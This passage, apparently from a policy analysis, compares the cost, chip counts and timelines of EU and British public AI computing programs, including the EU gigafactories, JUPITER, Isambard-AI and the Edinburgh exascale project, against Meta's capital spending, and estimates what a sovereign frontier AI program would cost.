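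The European Commission announced its AI gigafactories plan in February 2025, and an informal call for interest drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The formal process has been much slower.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | The EU amends the law that governs EuroHPC JU so that it can support gigafactories |
| July 30, 2026 | Bidding opens, with a deadline of November 12 |
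| October 2026 | EuroHPC JU moves the deadline to December 3 |
| November 5, 2026 | It moves the deadline for one of the two lots to February 4, 2027 |
| Early 2027 | Original date for choosing the winners |
| Mid-2028 | Original target for opening |

Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that EuroHPC JU had received no bids before the October extension. This may mean little, since companies often submit large bids in the last few days. The November extension is more worrying. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says that member states needed more time to finish their national budget procedures and commit money. Anyone who had already submitted a bid had to resubmit it. The winners are supposed to open their sites within 18 months of selection, so the later deadline could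 easily delay some openings until late 2028.

National commitments are small so far. Spain and Portugal had committed €200 million for the first phase by October, and Spain another €50 million for the second, but they had no agreement on a joint project, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). Some governments may also have missed the chance to spend leftover pandemic recovery funds on gigafactories. A Council of the EU text (2025) allowed this, but the funds had an August 2026 deadline, only a month after bidding opened.

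Five countries back bids for the three largest sites, according to *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026). Nokia and four other companies formed a consortium in November and plan to spread their computing capacity across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, as Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026) reports. The tender allows this if at least one site is large enough to qualify by itself. Spreading the chips across countries brings in more governments to pay, but it makes a single large training run harder.

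### Edinburgh and Bristol

Britain announced plans for its first exascale supercomputer, a machine in the same class as Frontier and JUPITER, in the March 2023 budget. That October the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved the £800 million project, along with another £500 million for AI computing, and said its predecessor had promised the money without budgeting for it. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine.

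In June 2025 the same Labour government revived the project with up to £750 million. At the time, it expected the machine to open in 2027, more than four years after the first announcement. Much like the gap between authorization and appropriation in the United States, a British minister can announce a computer years before the Treasury sets aside the money, and a new government can easily drop it in the meantime.

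Isambard-AI, in Bristol, survived because the government had already committed its money. It cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. The government chose Bristol in September 2023. A first stage with 168 chips was running by spring 2024, and the whole machine opened in July 2025. Its builders saved time by using prefabricated data center modules. Twenty-two months is quick for a public project, but xAI installed about eighteen times as many chips at Colossus in four months.

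Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful AI computer, could deliver about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the whole machine ran for a hundred days. Belfield gives almost exactly the same figure for GPT-4, so Isambard-AI could have trained the leading model of 2023 two years later.

In January 2025 the British government promised to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. It later set a target of 420 × 10¹⁸ low-precision operations a second, which is about 110,000 H100-equivalents, or twenty times Isambard-AI's capacity. The government set aside more than £1 billion. At today's price of about $21,000 per H100-equivalent, the extra chips and their buildings would cost about $2.2 billion (£1.6 billion). But if computing per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year, £1 billion should be enough for chips bought in late 2028.

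The British government has also given its Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million. The unit invests in British AI companies, helps them get computing time and pays for research data, but it doesn't train frontier models. One of its first projects, OpenBind, received up to £8 million to collect data on how drugs attach to proteins.

### Every program beside one quarter of Meta's spending

Meta spends the least of the four hyperscalers, with capital spending of $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

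| Program | Public money | Years | H100-equivalents | Megawatts | Share of one year's GDP | Announcement to operation | Share of Meta's quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | €500 million | 2022 to about 2031 | 24,000 | About 17 | 0.003% | 39 months | 1.6% |
| All EuroHPC supercomputers and AI factories | About €10 billion | 2021–2027 | – | – | 0.05% | Varies | 33% |
| Gigafactories | €10 billion, mostly not committed | From 2027 | At least 600,000 | At least 320 | 0.05% | About 40 months, if on time | 33% |
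| Edinburgh | Up to £750 million | From 2025 | – | – | 0.02% | Over four years, if on time | 2.9% |
| Isambard-AI | £225 million | 2023–2025 | 5,400 | About 5 | 0.007% | 22 months | 0.9% |
| Twentyfold expansion | Over £1 billion | 2025–2030 | 110,000 in total | About 60 | 0.03% | Five years | 3.8% |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | From 2025 | – | – | 0.02% | – | 1.9% |

(A dash means that the figure is unavailable or doesn't apply. The conversions use $1.14 to the euro and about $1.33 to the pound. Power for the gigafactories and the twentyfold expansion assumes Rubin chips. GDP is the EU's for European programs and Britain's for British ones. JUPITER is also part of the second row.)

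Meta spent more in those three months than the €30 billion in public and private funding for the gigafactories. The four British programs total about £2.5 billion, which Meta spends in nine days.

### Would these governments pay for the frontier?

One reading of the table is that European governments won't pay for frontier AI even when they say it matters. In 2025 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called a European AI "essential for our future independence", and EuroHPC JU says the gigafactories will enable "large-scale frontier AI training". Yet the EU has firmly committed only €1 billion to the gigafactories, and national governments have delayed the bidding because their own money wasn't ready. Britain also cancelled its best-known supercomputer within weeks of an election.

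The other reading is that most of these programs were never meant to reach the frontier. JUPITER and Isambard-AI give climate scientists and ten-person startups machines they couldn't afford themselves, and these users don't need a million chips. On this reading, Meta's budget is a poor standard for judging the programs.

This second reading fits JUPITER, the AI factories and nearly everything Britain has bought, but not the gigafactories, which the EU designed to train very large models. Even so, their minimum size would already be too small for frontier training when they opened. These programs suggest that European governments will readily pay hundreds of millions for shared research computers, but have not yet shown that they will pay tens of billions for anything larger.

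The programs also provide less independence than their supporters suggest. The chips in JUPITER and Isambard-AI are American, and those in the gigafactories will be too, as Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. Open Future points out that American cloud companies may also be the gigafactories' main customers, and that the services they run there may be exempt from the sovereignty rules. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70% have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

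Owning the chips still gives a government some protection. When Washington's licensing order led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, foreign users lost access immediately. A government with its own computers could keep running an openly released model it had downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries should aim for this capability, which they estimate would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Britain has already spent about $300 million on Isambard-AI.

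### What sovereign AI would cost

Woodward and Rogoyski go further and argue that no country except the United States and China is on a credible path to training its own frontier models. They cite costs that keep multiplying, a shortage of researchers, and know-how that money alone can't buy. They say cheaper computing doesn't solve the problem because it only lets a determined country build last year's model.

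Their argument is convincing for Britain. Building 5.5 gigawatts of capacity, as much as OpenAI or Anthropic at the end of 2026, would cost Britain roughly 2% of its GDP each year for three years, not much less than it spends on defense.

The EU's economy is more than five times as large as Britain's, so the same 5.5 gigawatts would take a smaller share of its GDP. They would cost €64 billion to €76 billion a year for three years, or 0.3% to 0.4% of GDP, which is no more than the Manhattan Project's share of US GDP in its peak year. Woodward and Rogoyski note that European industrial electricity costs about twice as much as American electricity, but this would add only about $0.6 billion a year to a gigawatt site that costs $8.5 billion.

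The EU could afford a frontier program, but it has no easy way to pay for one. Its budget is only about €190 billion a year, and most of that goes to farmers, poorer regions and other existing programs. National governments would have to contribute directly or agree to borrow together. They have borrowed together on a large scale once, when they agreed in July 2020 to raise €750 billion for recovery from the pandemic. They reached that agreement two months after the Commission proposed it, but the main payments began only a year later.

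Europe would also need American permission to import the chips. The program would have to buy about 3.5 million H100-equivalents a year, less than a tenth of what the world bought in 2026, but nearly all of them would come from American companies. The US government could refuse to license the exports if it wanted the chips for its own program or didn't want a European rival.
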